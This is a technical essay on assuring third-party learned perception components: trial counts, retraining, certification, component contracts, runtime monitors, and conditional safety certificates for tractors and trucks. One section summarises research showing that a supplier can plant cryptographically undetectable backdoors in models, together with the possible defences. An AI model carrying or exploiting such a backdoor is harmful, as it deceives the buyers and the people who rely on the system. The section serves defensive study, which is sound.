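Software that estimates distance from the point where an object meets a flat road relies on the correct camera height. Suppose the supplier set up its software for cars with the camera 1.4 metres above the road, and an adopter installs it in a van with the camera at 2 metres without changing the setting. The estimated distance is then too short by the ratio of the two heights, so a pedestrian 80 metres away appears to be at 56 metres. The estimate is even more sensitive to tilt, and a few heavy suitcases in the boot can tilt a car by more than a tenth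 of a degree. From 1.4 metres up, the line of sight to that pedestrian's feet is only one degree below the horizontal, so tilting the camera up by a tenth of a degree reduces the estimate from 80 metres to 73.

A new camera can make a model perform worse even if the camera is perfectly calibrated. In the AMLAS example, the developers accept images from a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. Resolution alone would be weak evidence, because cameras with the same resolution can have different fields of view. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away is about 16 pixels wide. At 100 degrees, the sign is about 8 pixels wide, which leaves the model a quarter as many pixels to recognise it from. Cameras also differ in exposure, noise and colour processing, and a camera maker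 can change some of these in a software update.

An adopter can measure the effect by mounting the old and new cameras on one vehicle, recording the same roads at the same time, and comparing the model's errors on the two recordings. A supplier could do this only if it had the adopter's camera and knew its mounting position. Weather poses a similar problem. Synthetic rain in a test image shows how well the model performs with rain in the scene, but drops and dirt on the lens depend on the housing, the heater and whether a wiper passes in front, so the adopter needs tests in real rain with the real housing.

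### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the detector then makes no mistakes in *n* trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would make a clean record less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p* gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the adopter can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. A claim of at most 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. Demonstrating aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

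The calculation assumes independent trials, but successive video frames are not independent. A 30-frame-per-second camera on a car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h records about 170 frames of the sign over the last 80 metres. If a branch hides part of the sign, the detector may well miss it in frame after frame. At that rate, a test of 30,000 frames might contain fewer than 180 signs, and counting signs instead of frames raises the upper bound from 0.01 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

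The trials must also represent the adopter's use. If 1 per cent of the 30,000 trials took place in fog, the adopter has only 300 trials in fog, and can claim only that the failure rate there is at most 1 in 100. Establishing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 separately for each of the 1,728 combinations in the AMLAS example would take about 52 million trials. Suppliers can reduce the number by grouping conditions or using simulation, but they must then justify the grouping or the simulator. An adopter can add 5,000 trials of its own to a supplier's 25,000 only if both sets represent the adopter's use.

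### What retraining does to the evidence

When the supplier retrains the model, the count of clean trials starts again at zero. If the supplier kept its recordings, it can cheaply run the new model on all 30,000 of them, and a clean result supports the same bound as before. This works only if nobody used the recordings in the retraining. If a developer finds ten failures, adds those cases to the training data and repeats the test, the failures will probably disappear, but the test is no longer independent. A supplier that retrains this way every month therefore needs new test data each month.

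Some trials can't be run on recorded drives. If the new model makes the car brake earlier, a second later the car will be in a different place than it was in the recording, and the video will no longer show what its camera would see. The adopter then needs new drives or a simulator.

Evidence about rare failures in an old model applies to a new one only if the two are extremely similar. Two models that give the same answer on 99.9 per cent of inputs still differ on 10 in every 10,000, which is ten times the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 that the evidence was meant to support. The same problem arises when an adopter compresses a model to fit a small computer, because the supplier's 30,000 trials on its own servers tested a different model.

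### Certifying the data, the training and the model separately

A certificate for a learned component must identify the data, training run and weights it covers. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) found no existing certification scheme for machine learning and proposed one based on this idea in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*. In conventional software certification, an authority specifies a property, what to examine and what evidence to collect, and an accredited laboratory collects the evidence. Their scheme keeps this arrangement but uses separate specifications for the training data, the training process and the model in operation. The authority must also define each property and how to check it, because words such as "robustness" have no generally accepted definition for learned models.

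They tried the scheme on a deep-learning model that detects malware from measurements of a computer's performance. The property was robustness against attackers who alter those measurements to hide malware.

1. For the data, the examiners looked for examples that an attacker might have planted in the training set. They found none, so the data passed.
2. For the process, they inspected the training code and intermediate versions of the model for two techniques that strengthen a model against attack. The developers had used neither, so the process failed.
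3. For the model, they sent it disguised malware and required it to catch more than 95 per cent. It caught none, so the model failed.

The authority can issue a separate certificate for each part that passes or combine the results into one. Separate certificates could easily mislead a buyer. For example, this detector could have earned a robustness certificate for its data while missing every disguised attack. Anisetti and colleagues argue that the three results together explain more than a test of the model alone, since the missing techniques account for the model's failure. That is plausible, but they didn't retrain the detector with those techniques to see whether it would pass.

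The scheme also needs the supplier's cooperation, because an adopter could arrange the test of the model, but only the supplier can give a laboratory access to its training data and code. Anisetti and colleagues left open how to combine certificates when an application contains several learned parts, as autonomous systems usually do.

Members of the same group later extended the malware example to accuracy and privacy. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (2023) addresses models that change or deteriorate in service. It proposes keeping several models ready, checking their properties during operation, and replacing the active model when another supports the required property better. This work is all still research, and an adopter can't yet buy such a certificate the way it can buy one for a chip under ISO 26262.

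### Backdoors that a buyer cannot find

The failures considered so far are accidental, but a dishonest supplier could also introduce one on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm hides a backdoor in the model. With a secret key, it can get any loan application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount. The bank tests the model on data it held back and finds it as accurate as the firm promised.

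Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can plant a backdoor that the buyer has no feasible way to detect. A buyer with unlimited computing time might find it, but any test that could find it in a reasonable time could also be used to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe cannot be solved that quickly. The details depend on what the buyer can see.

A buyer with query access can submit inputs and read the outputs, as with a remote service. A supplier can backdoor any model so that such a buyer, without the key, can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which also let computers confirm that a software update came from its maker. Even someone who has seen examples of backdoored inputs can't produce a new one. The proof doesn't cover buyers who can inspect the model's internals.

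Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability that holds even when the buyer has the weights, but only for two fairly simple types of model that rely heavily on random numbers. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A buyer who examines the whole model and all the training data still can't feasibly distinguish the model from an honest one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same limit for deep networks whose weights the buyer can see.

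More testing doesn't help, because backdoored inputs almost never occur by chance and an attacker has to make them. An adopter's 30,000 clean trials may be good evidence that a detector fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs, but they don't show how it behaves on backdoored ones. The three-part certificate has a similar weakness. In the construction for buyers who have the weights, an examiner would find clean data and an honest training algorithm, and the model would test the same as an honestly trained one. The result is also a reason not to rely only on evidence about the finished model, as the FAA's criticism of ED-324 might encourage. To rule out this kind of tampering, someone has to control or check the random numbers used in training.

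The theorems prove that a supplier could plant a backdoor, but they are not evidence that any supplier has done so. They also assume that the attacker can change the input directly. Someone attacking a car's camera would have to alter the scene or tamper with the image before it reaches the model, which may be much harder than editing a loan application. Even so, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor.

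"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers three defences that don't require finding the backdoor. First, a supplier could prove mathematically that it carried out the training correctly, using random numbers provided by the buyer or generated jointly by several parties. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach suits a supplier that only rents out computing power, but is much harder to apply when the buyer is paying for expertise and doesn't know what the correct training procedure would be. Second, the buyer could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this. Third, the buyer could add random noise to each input before passing it to the model. This works if the buyer knows how much the attacker can change an input. However, an attacker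 who knows about the noise can make larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may make the model useless.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a buyer can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. The defence uses regularities in the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. In the simplest case, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and the buyer wants the answer for 5 but suspects that the supplier has tampered with that input. The buyer picks a random number, say 12, asks the model about 17 and 12, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The correct answers are 51 and 36, and their difference, 15, is the correct answer for 5. The attacker couldn't have known which two inputs the buyer would use, and the buyer can repeat the procedure with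 other random numbers in case the model is wrong on some of them.

This works because the correct answers follow a simple rule. Nobody knows a comparable rule for whether an image contains a pedestrian, so the defence doesn't yet offer much to a buyer of camera software. An adopter that doesn't trust its supplier can still limit what the component can do alone. For example, a car could compare the detector's reports with a map of stop signs from another company. An attacker who wanted to hide a sign would then also have to corrupt the map, though the map wouldn't help with a temporary sign at roadworks.

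## Component contracts and how they combine

A component contract states what a component assumes and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold, precisely enough for an engineer or a program to work out whether two parts fit together. A safety manual, by contrast, lists assumptions of use in prose, and an engineer has to compare them with the vehicle one by one. According to *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014), the aim of component contracts is to let a manufacturer subcontract parts of a system and still be sure that the parts will integrate correctly. These contracts are technical statements, separate from the legal agreements between the companies.

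### The rules

In this theory, a behaviour is a complete record of every speed, distance and signal in one run. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours in which the assumptions hold and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. A component M, treated as the set of behaviours it can produce, satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumptions do. When the assumptions don't hold, the component may do anything, so a detector whose contract assumes speeds up to 6 m/s can miss every person at 7 m/s without violating the contract.

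Engineers usually write that exemption into the guarantee by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A means every behaviour outside A. Exactly the same components satisfy this "saturated" version, and it makes contracts easier to combine. Most later work follows the rules in *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018). For saturated contracts, they are:

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
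|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | M ∩ A ⊆ G | Whenever the assumptions hold, so does the guarantee |
| Replacement of (A, G) by (A′, G′) | A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G | The new contract assumes no more and guarantees no less |
| Combination: guarantee | G₁ ∩ G₂ | Both guarantees hold |
| Combination: assumption | (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) | Both assumptions hold, except where the components' own guarantees already rule a behaviour out |

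Suppose a detector's contract assumes speeds up to 6 m/s and guarantees to report any pedestrian within 12 m in 0.3 seconds. A new version that works up to 8 m/s and out to 15 m can replace it without anyone re-examining the rest of the system. A version that works out to 20 m but only up to 5 m/s can't, because its assumption about speed is stricter. It might still suit a robot that never exceeds 5 m/s, but someone would have to check that the robot stays within that limit.

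To illustrate the last line of the table, suppose the adopter adds a speed limiter that assumes nothing and guarantees that the robot never exceeds 5 m/s. The combined contract no longer needs the detector's assumption that speed stays at or below 6 m/s, because the limiter now guarantees this and the outside world doesn't have to.

The rule is less helpful when two components depend on each other. Suppose the detector works only while the robot is slow, and the robot slows down only when the detector reports someone. If the robot is moving fast and the detector reports no one, neither component has broken its contract.

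### A robot that cannot stop in time

An adopter puts the original detector, with its 12 m range, on a robot whose brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 1.5 m/s every second. A pedestrian comes within range while the robot is travelling at speed *v*. The robot covers 0.5*v* metres before the brakes act, because the detector may take 0.3 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2. Braking then takes *v*²/(2 × 1.5) metres, so the total is

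0.5*v* + *v*²/3.

The robot needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s. It needs 15 m to stop from 6 m/s but has only 12 m, so it hits the pedestrian at about 3 m/s. The detector met its guarantee and the brakes performed as specified. The 6 m/s in the contract was the highest speed at which the detector works and was not based on the robot's brakes.

Setting the total to 12 m gives a speed limit of about 5.3 m/s. The adopter can cap the speed at that limit, buy a detector with a range of 15 m, or fit brakes that achieve 2 m/s².

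Even the 5.3 m/s limit assumes that the pedestrian stands still, which neither contract mentions. If the pedestrian walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the limit drops to about 4 m/s. Someone who steps out from behind a shelf 3 m ahead is safe only if the robot travels below about 2.3 m/s. The contract for the whole robot therefore needs assumptions about the site, and the operator has to ensure that they hold.

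The two sides must also mean the same thing by "12 m". If the supplier measured from the camera, and the camera sits 0.8 m behind the front bumper, the robot has only 11.2 m and the limit falls to about 5.1 m/s. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that contracts are insufficient when an interface doesn't preserve the meaning of what passes through it. Veit found the same problem in the low-level code that runs models on processors, where two suppliers can truthfully describe their products in the same words even though the products give different results. Veit proposes putting a measurement procedure in every contract and trying it on an implementation that passes basic tests but breaks the contract. The procedure is too weak if it doesn't distinguish that implementation from one that meets the contract.

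### Working out what a missing part must do

An adopter often has most of a system already and needs to tell a supplier what the last part must do. A contract operation called the quotient works this out, and *Pacti* (2023) describes a software tool for such calculations. If the whole system has the contract (A, G) and the existing parts together have (A₁, G₁), the missing part may assume A ∩ G₁ and must then guarantee G ∩ A₁. It can rely on whatever the system assumes and whatever the existing parts guarantee. In return, it must achieve the system's goal and keep the existing parts' assumptions true. The second requirement is easy to leave out of an order to a supplier.

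Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, measured what happens when someone leaves it out. Their simulated warehouse robot had to cross a floor and stop at a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker who walked across its path. Every part was fixed except the controller. The perception software's reports could be up to 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance to the worker by up to 0.30 m. These limits held only while the robot turned slowly. To be sure of staying 0.40 m away despite these errors and any movement since the last report, a controller at the top speed of 0.5 m/s has to keep the reported distance above about 1.6 m.

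The researchers checked 384 controller designs against two requirements. The first covered only the mission, on the assumption that the other parts were perfect. Of the 112 designs that met it, 88 broke the system's requirement when the other parts performed only as well as their contracts required. The second requirement was derived from the quotient, and the 12 designs that met it were all safe.

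When a language model picked from the full menu of designs to meet the mission-only requirement, its first choice was safe, but three of twenty further choices were among the 88 unsafe designs. The researchers ran one of those three in 30 standard simulated runs, and it kept the worker safe in all of them, so ordinary testing didn't reveal the problem. They then searched for conditions near the limits of the other parts' contracts and found that the robot came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 m, although every other part kept its guarantee. A different controller turned too fast before docking, which broke an assumption of the software that tracks the robot's position. In all nine runs, the robot reported that it had docked while standing 0.26 m away.

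The derived requirement was also overcautious. In a trial with 288 of the designs, 24 were safe, but the requirement admitted only 12. When the researchers allowed perception reports to be 0.80 seconds old, 12 designs were still safe and it admitted none. The language model also chose a safe design when it received the other parts' limits in ordinary English, without formulas. This is only weak evidence that a plain description is enough, because it was a single choice and the model's first choice under the mission-only requirement was also safe. An adopter could still give a supplier such a description, but the adopter would have to update it by hand whenever another part changed.

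### Two detectors that share a weakness

To reduce missed pedestrians, an adopter might buy detectors from two suppliers and have the vehicle brake when either one reports someone. Suppose each detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If they always miss the same people, the joint rate is 1 per cent and the second detector adds nothing. Both suppliers' guarantees hold in either case, because they limit how often each detector fails, not how often both fail together.

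Two suppliers' detectors could easily share a weakness if both started from the same pretrained model or trained on the same public images. Even if only a tenth of each detector's misses come from a shared cause and the rest are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about 0.11 per cent of the time, roughly eleven times as often as if all their misses were independent.

The adopter can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same recordings and counting the people that both missed. Neither supplier can do this without the other's detector. Supporting a joint miss rate of 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 independent encounters without a joint miss.

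*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines contracts that hold only with some probability. If one contract holds with probability *p*₁ and another with *p*₂, both hold with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, however their failures are related. When a system needs every component to work, two contracts that each hold with 99 per cent probability give at least 98 per cent for the whole, and ten give at least 90 per cent. A system with many learned components therefore needs a very high probability for each contract, or evidence about how the components' failures are related.

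Vin and colleagues also show how suppliers' guarantees can reduce an adopter's testing. Their simulated car brakes automatically, using the median of three distance readings. The radar's maker guarantees accurate readings if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. The researchers proved this case and used their simulation budget to test the remaining conditions, which gave a stronger guarantee than using the same budget to test the whole system.

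Suppose both conditions hold in 80 per cent of an adopter's driving, and tests support 95 per cent accuracy in the rest. The overall figure is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 99 per cent. An adopter in a rainier place would get a lower figure from the same sensors. The proof also holds only if the makers' guarantees are true. The simulated sensors were simple, as each just added an error to the true distance.

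### Contracts for learned perception

The main objection to component contracts is that learned perception has no complete specification. Nobody can fully specify "pedestrian", for example, so a guarantee to report "any pedestrian" may be precise about distance and timing but leave open what the detector has to find.

One response is to specify the output the rest of the system needs instead of specifying what the image contains. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35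 degrees away from it.

The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement, but not the camera or the network. They allowed the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and used a program to find which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. The result is the weakest assumption about the network that the rest of the system needs for safety, and any network that meets it is acceptable.

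Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. If the network wrongly places it on the line, or wrongly reports that it is pointing straight ahead, the controller still steers left, so the requirement allows either mistake alone. If the network makes both mistakes at once, the controller goes straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. An engineer can test a network against this requirement without defining what a taxiway looks like. The requirements were also compact. With positions divided into three bands, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption about the network had 7. With 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

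Proving that TaxiNet always meets the assumption was infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed checking it during operation. A monitor aborts the run when the network's estimates depart from the permitted sequences. Within the model, this keeps the aircraft safe however badly the network performs. But the monitor doesn't have the aircraft's true position, so it has to reject some harmless sequences. The probability of an abort approaches 1 the longer the aircraft taxis, though it rises more slowly with a more accurate network. A monitor like this would be much less useful in a system that, unlike a taxiing aircraft, has no safe way to stop.

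This approach would not catch a missed pedestrian. Aircraft positions change gradually, so some bad estimates stand out when compared with the estimates around them. But a detector that misses someone gives the same output as it would for an empty aisle, and only another source of information can reveal the mistake. A second detector helps only to the extent that it doesn't miss the same people.

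### Probabilities and monitors

Another response to the objection is to drop the absolute guarantee and state how often the component is right on labelled examples from specified operating conditions. The people who label the examples then decide what counts as a pedestrian. A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and recorded how often it confused each position or direction with another. TaxiNet chose the correct position band, out of five, 62.39 per cent of the time and the correct direction band, out of three, 69.99 per cent of the time. The study then used these error rates in a model of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway.

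An adopter can measure such error rates even on a remote service, but the study's runtime guard needs access to the network's internals. The guard checks for patterns of activity associated with earlier mistakes, and if it finds one, the system takes another picture. It accepted 82.1 per cent of the images. Accuracy on those rose to 65.78 per cent for position and 76 per cent for direction, a modest gain for rejecting nearly a fifth of the images.

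The model also gives every new picture the same 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, so three rejections in a row would happen only about 0.6 per cent of the time. But in fog, the next picture is likely to be as bad as the last. The calculation also assumes that conditions in service match those in the test images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, and therefore analyses them as separate scenarios.

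*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract to correct a component while it runs. The perception contract gives the range of outputs the component might produce in each true situation. This range must cover the component's real errors, and the controller must stay safe for every output in it. During operation, the correction software works backwards from an output to the situations that could have caused it, and the controller responds to the most dangerous one. If a detector reports that the next car is 30 m away but could have reported 30 m for a car as close as 22 m, the controller acts as if the distance were 22 m.

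Miao and colleagues simulated a car that used two older networks to follow its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead in different kinds of weather. The correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios that ended in one without it, and the corrected runs took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to errors that the contract, learned from data, didn't fully cover. A contract learned this way needs the same kind of evidence as the detector, including new evidence after retraining.

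Monitors have also worked on physical hardware. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, with 20 written requirements on matters such as where the arm makes contact and how much force it applies. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. The physical tests also exposed hardware limitations in cases where the simulation had appeared to satisfy the requirements.

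### Devices that negotiate

If programs can check contracts, two devices could in principle agree on terms when they first meet. For example, a robot that needs to travel at 6 m/s would request a range of 15 m from a site's detector. If the detector could guarantee only 12 m, the robot would calculate that it can accept if it stays below 5.3 m/s. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) lists trustworthy self-integration, in which such systems connect and cooperate by themselves, among the urgent engineering challenges.

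The arithmetic is easy, but negotiation has other requirements. Both devices need the same definitions, including the point from which the 12 m is measured. They also need a safe default, such as leaving the robot parked, in case no terms are acceptable. When Damera and colleagues allowed older perception reports, none of the 288 designs in that trial met the recalculated requirement. Negotiation also can't reveal that two detectors came from the same pretrained model unless their contracts disclose it. Finally, the robot needs some evidence that the detector can deliver what it offers, so some proposals have devices evaluate safety certificates when they connect.

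## Safety certificates evaluated when machines connect

A farmer who hitches one company's baler to another company's tractor creates a system that no engineer may have examined. The farmer can't do a hazard analysis, and neither manufacturer knows what the other machine guarantees. Checking every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. Ten tractors, twenty implements and five sensors are only 35 products, but they make 1,000 combinations. Some researchers therefore propose certifying each product separately and leaving a few conditions for the machines to check when they connect and while they work.

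### Moving part of certification into operation

Rushby proposed the general idea in 2007 and called it just-in-time certification. Some systems get their final configuration only when somebody installs them or switches them on. A certifier working in advance has to consider every possible configuration, but a program that runs at installation or startup needs to check only the actual one. The program can do only the calculations, so people still have to judge beforehand whether the argument is convincing and the risk acceptable.

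Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, suggested writing parts of an assurance case as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

S is the design, R is the safety requirement, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions under which the design provably meets the requirement. Once engineers have written the assumptions this precisely, a program can monitor some of them. If one fails, the system may need to start a recovery, or it may only need to log the failure if the assumption doesn't matter at that moment. Rushby intended these checks to supplement the work done before deployment.

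A monitor can't check every assumption. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit supplying the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby points out that a program couldn't have monitored this assumption directly, because it isn't always possible to tell which components are faulty.

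### Guarantees, demands and runtime evidence

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, applied the idea to machines from different manufacturers. They call their certificates Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts. *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) explains how one works.

A guarantee is a safety requirement that a machine will meet if certain conditions hold. Some conditions are demands, which are safety requirements that another machine must meet. A demand resembles an assumption of use, except that software checks it against the other machine's guarantees. The other conditions are runtime evidence, meaning facts that the machines check during operation, such as whether the temperature is within a permitted range. A combination of safe machines isn't automatically safe, so some runtime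 evidence concerns the combination itself, such as whether two position sensors depend on the same satellite receiver.

Every condition is either true or false, and a Boolean function combines them. If a guarantee G requires demand D₁ and also either demand D₂ or runtime evidence R, the function is

G = D₁ ∧ (D₂ ∨ R),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A machine that offers several levels of guarantee has one function for each level, and its software selects the best level whose function is true.

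A safety expert, an independent organisation or an authorised body checks the argument and evidence by hand, and issues the certificate once satisfied that each guarantee holds whenever its function is true. After that, no person needs to review the particular combination of machines. Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), treats the result of the evaluation as a safety certificate for the combined system, which the machines can use to decide whether to run.

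### A tractor, a baler and a scanner

A round baler picks up a row of cut crop, called a swath, and rolls it into bales. Tractor Implement Management (TIM) technology lets the baler control the tractor's speed and steering. In the example that Schneider, Trapp and colleagues use, the farmer mounts a scanner on the front of the tractor to measure where the swath lies and how much crop is in it. The baler drives the tractor along the swath, stops it when the bale reaches a set size, and ejects the bale. The driver then restarts the process.

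The example assumes manufacturers have agreed that whoever supplies the controlling application is responsible for the whole combination. The baler's manufacturer therefore analyses the hazards of the tractor, baler and scanner working together. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving when it should be standing still. ISO 25119, the safety standard for agricultural machinery, rates such hazards by agricultural performance level (AgPL), and level d is stricter than level c. Someone standing in front of the tractor could die and could do nothing to prevent it, so the rating depends on how often people are there. Near houses, where the manufacturer assumes bystanders are exposed for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time, the hazard requires level d. Where exposure is 0.1 to 1 per cent, level c is enough.

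If the manufacturer demanded level d everywhere, a tractor that offers only level c couldn't use the full automation even in a remote field. The certificate avoids this by defining three levels of guarantee:

1. The high level allows full automation everywhere and requires AgPL d.
2. The medium level allows full automation only in places where bystanders are unlikely.
3. The default level is always available, but the tractor may not steer itself or move off from a standstill.

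A simplified certificate for the baler could use these functions:

High = T_d ∧ S
Medium = T_c ∧ S ∧ R
Default = true

T_d is a demand that the tractor guarantee protection against unintended movement at level d, and T_c is the same demand at level c or higher. S is a demand that the scanner locate the swath reliably enough. R is runtime evidence, from a satellite position and a map, that the tractor is far from houses and playgrounds.

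The evaluation starts with devices that don't depend on others. The scanner runs its own checks and, if they succeed, sends its guarantee to the baler. The tractor might guarantee level d while both of its speed sensors work and level c when only one does. The baler's application uses these guarantees and the runtime evidence to work out its own level.

| Situation | T_d | T_c | S | R | Best level |
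|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works, next to a playground | true | true | true | false | High |
| One speed sensor has failed, remote field | false | true | true | true | Medium |
| One speed sensor has failed, next to a playground | false | true | true | false | Default |
| The scanner has failed, remote field | true | true | false | true | Default |

A failed demand therefore limits what the baler may do but doesn't necessarily stop the work. In the last case, the farmer could switch to the baler's standard mode, which doesn't need the scanner. But the functions don't make the change of level itself safe. If a sensor fails while the tractor is steering itself, the driver needs a warning and enough time to take over.

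The runtime evidence also has to be reliable. If the map is missing a new playground, R will be true in the wrong place and the baler will use the medium level there. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues acknowledge that the location check needs its own safety assurance, but assume for the example that engineers can provide it.

### Digital Dependability Identities

A ConSert holds only what the machines need for the evaluation. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues see it as a first step towards a much larger record, the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI). A component's DDI contains its safety claims, its demands on other components, and the argument and evidence supporting the claims, including hazard analyses and models of how failures spread. It can also record how far to trust the issuer. The supplier issues the DDI with the component and keeps it up to date throughout the component's life.

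The records would share a common format, so companies could exchange them without using the same engineering tools. An adopter could combine the DDIs of several parts into one for the whole system, and software could help find which parts of the safety argument a design change affects. This would help the car industry, where a company may have to assure more than a thousand variants of an engine and transmission control system in a year.

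The proposal includes a central registry of DDIs for machines already in use. The maker of a new swath scanner could look up which tractors and balers the scanner can safely work with, and learn of changes to those machines that might require changes to the scanner. Machines that form new combinations quickly would also carry their own DDIs and evaluate them on board.

Suppliers may not want competitors to read their hazard analyses, so a DDI can leave out internal details. A tractor company could state, without publishing the circuit or the code, that its tractor stops within two seconds of losing its speed signal. The common format would still have to require suppliers to disclose shared parts, such as a chip used in two supposedly independent sensors.

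Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, show how engineers can derive ConSerts from a full DDI. Their case is a pair of trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the first truck, and software controls the speed of the second. They rate the hazard of driving too close at ASIL D, the most demanding level for road vehicles. If both trucks are travelling at speed *v*, the safe distance is

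*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₂) − *v*²/(2*b*₁).

Here *ρ* is the second truck's reaction time, *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time, *b*₂ is its guaranteed minimum braking, and *b*₁ is the first truck's maximum braking.

Suppose both trucks travel at 20 m/s, with *a* = 1 m/s² and *b*₁ = 6 m/s². If the second truck reacts in half a second and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs a gap of about 19 m. If rain slows the wireless link and lengthens the truck's reaction time to one second, and a heavy load reduces its braking to 4 m/s², it needs about 42 m. A certificate based on fixed worst-case assumptions would always require 42 m. With runtime evidence about the link and the brakes, the trucks could drive 19 m apart whenever conditions allow. This is the main commercial argument for evaluating certificates during operation, because most of the fuel saving depends on a small gap.

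### What farm machinery does today

In 2015, according to Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, the Tractor Implement Management (TIM) applications on the market worked only with specific pairs of machines that the manufacturers had analysed together. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an industry association, has since introduced certification for combinations of different brands, which launched in 2019 according to OPE+'s *AEF debuts new Tractor Implement Management landing page*. By August 2020, Kubota had certified a series of tractors, as Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* reported. An implement can control these tractors' speed, direction, hydraulic valves, rear linkage and the shaft that powers the implement.

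AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* describes how a product gets its certificate and what happens in the field:

1. The manufacturer obtains a development certificate, which lets it try the product with other TIM machines.
2. A recognised laboratory runs AEF's conformance test on the product.
3. The laboratory or the manufacturer certifies the product again, this time with its final software and a production certificate.
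4. When a farmer first connects two machines, each checks that the other's digital certificate is valid, and they exchange a shared key.
5. The machines check the key when the farmer starts the combination, and the implement can control the tractor only if the check succeeds.

Under the audit certificate that AEF issued to the laboratory DLG TestService, the laboratory is responsible for the test results and AEF for the test software, while a third organisation, ENAMA, audits the laboratory. According to DLG TestService's *AEF ISOBUS Conformance Tests*, AEF lists products that pass in its database, where farmers can check compatibility. AEF requires products to meet safety standards, but it leaves responsibility for safety to the manufacturers alone and limits its own role to helping them ensure compatibility.

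TIM already has some of what ConSerts would require, namely common definitions, outside testing, and certificates that machines check without human help. But the check AEF describes determines only whether the implement may control the tractor. It doesn't determine which safety level this tractor and baler can support together, or whether they are next to a playground. If the tractor's protection against unintended movement dropped from level d to level c during the day, both digital certificates would still be valid.

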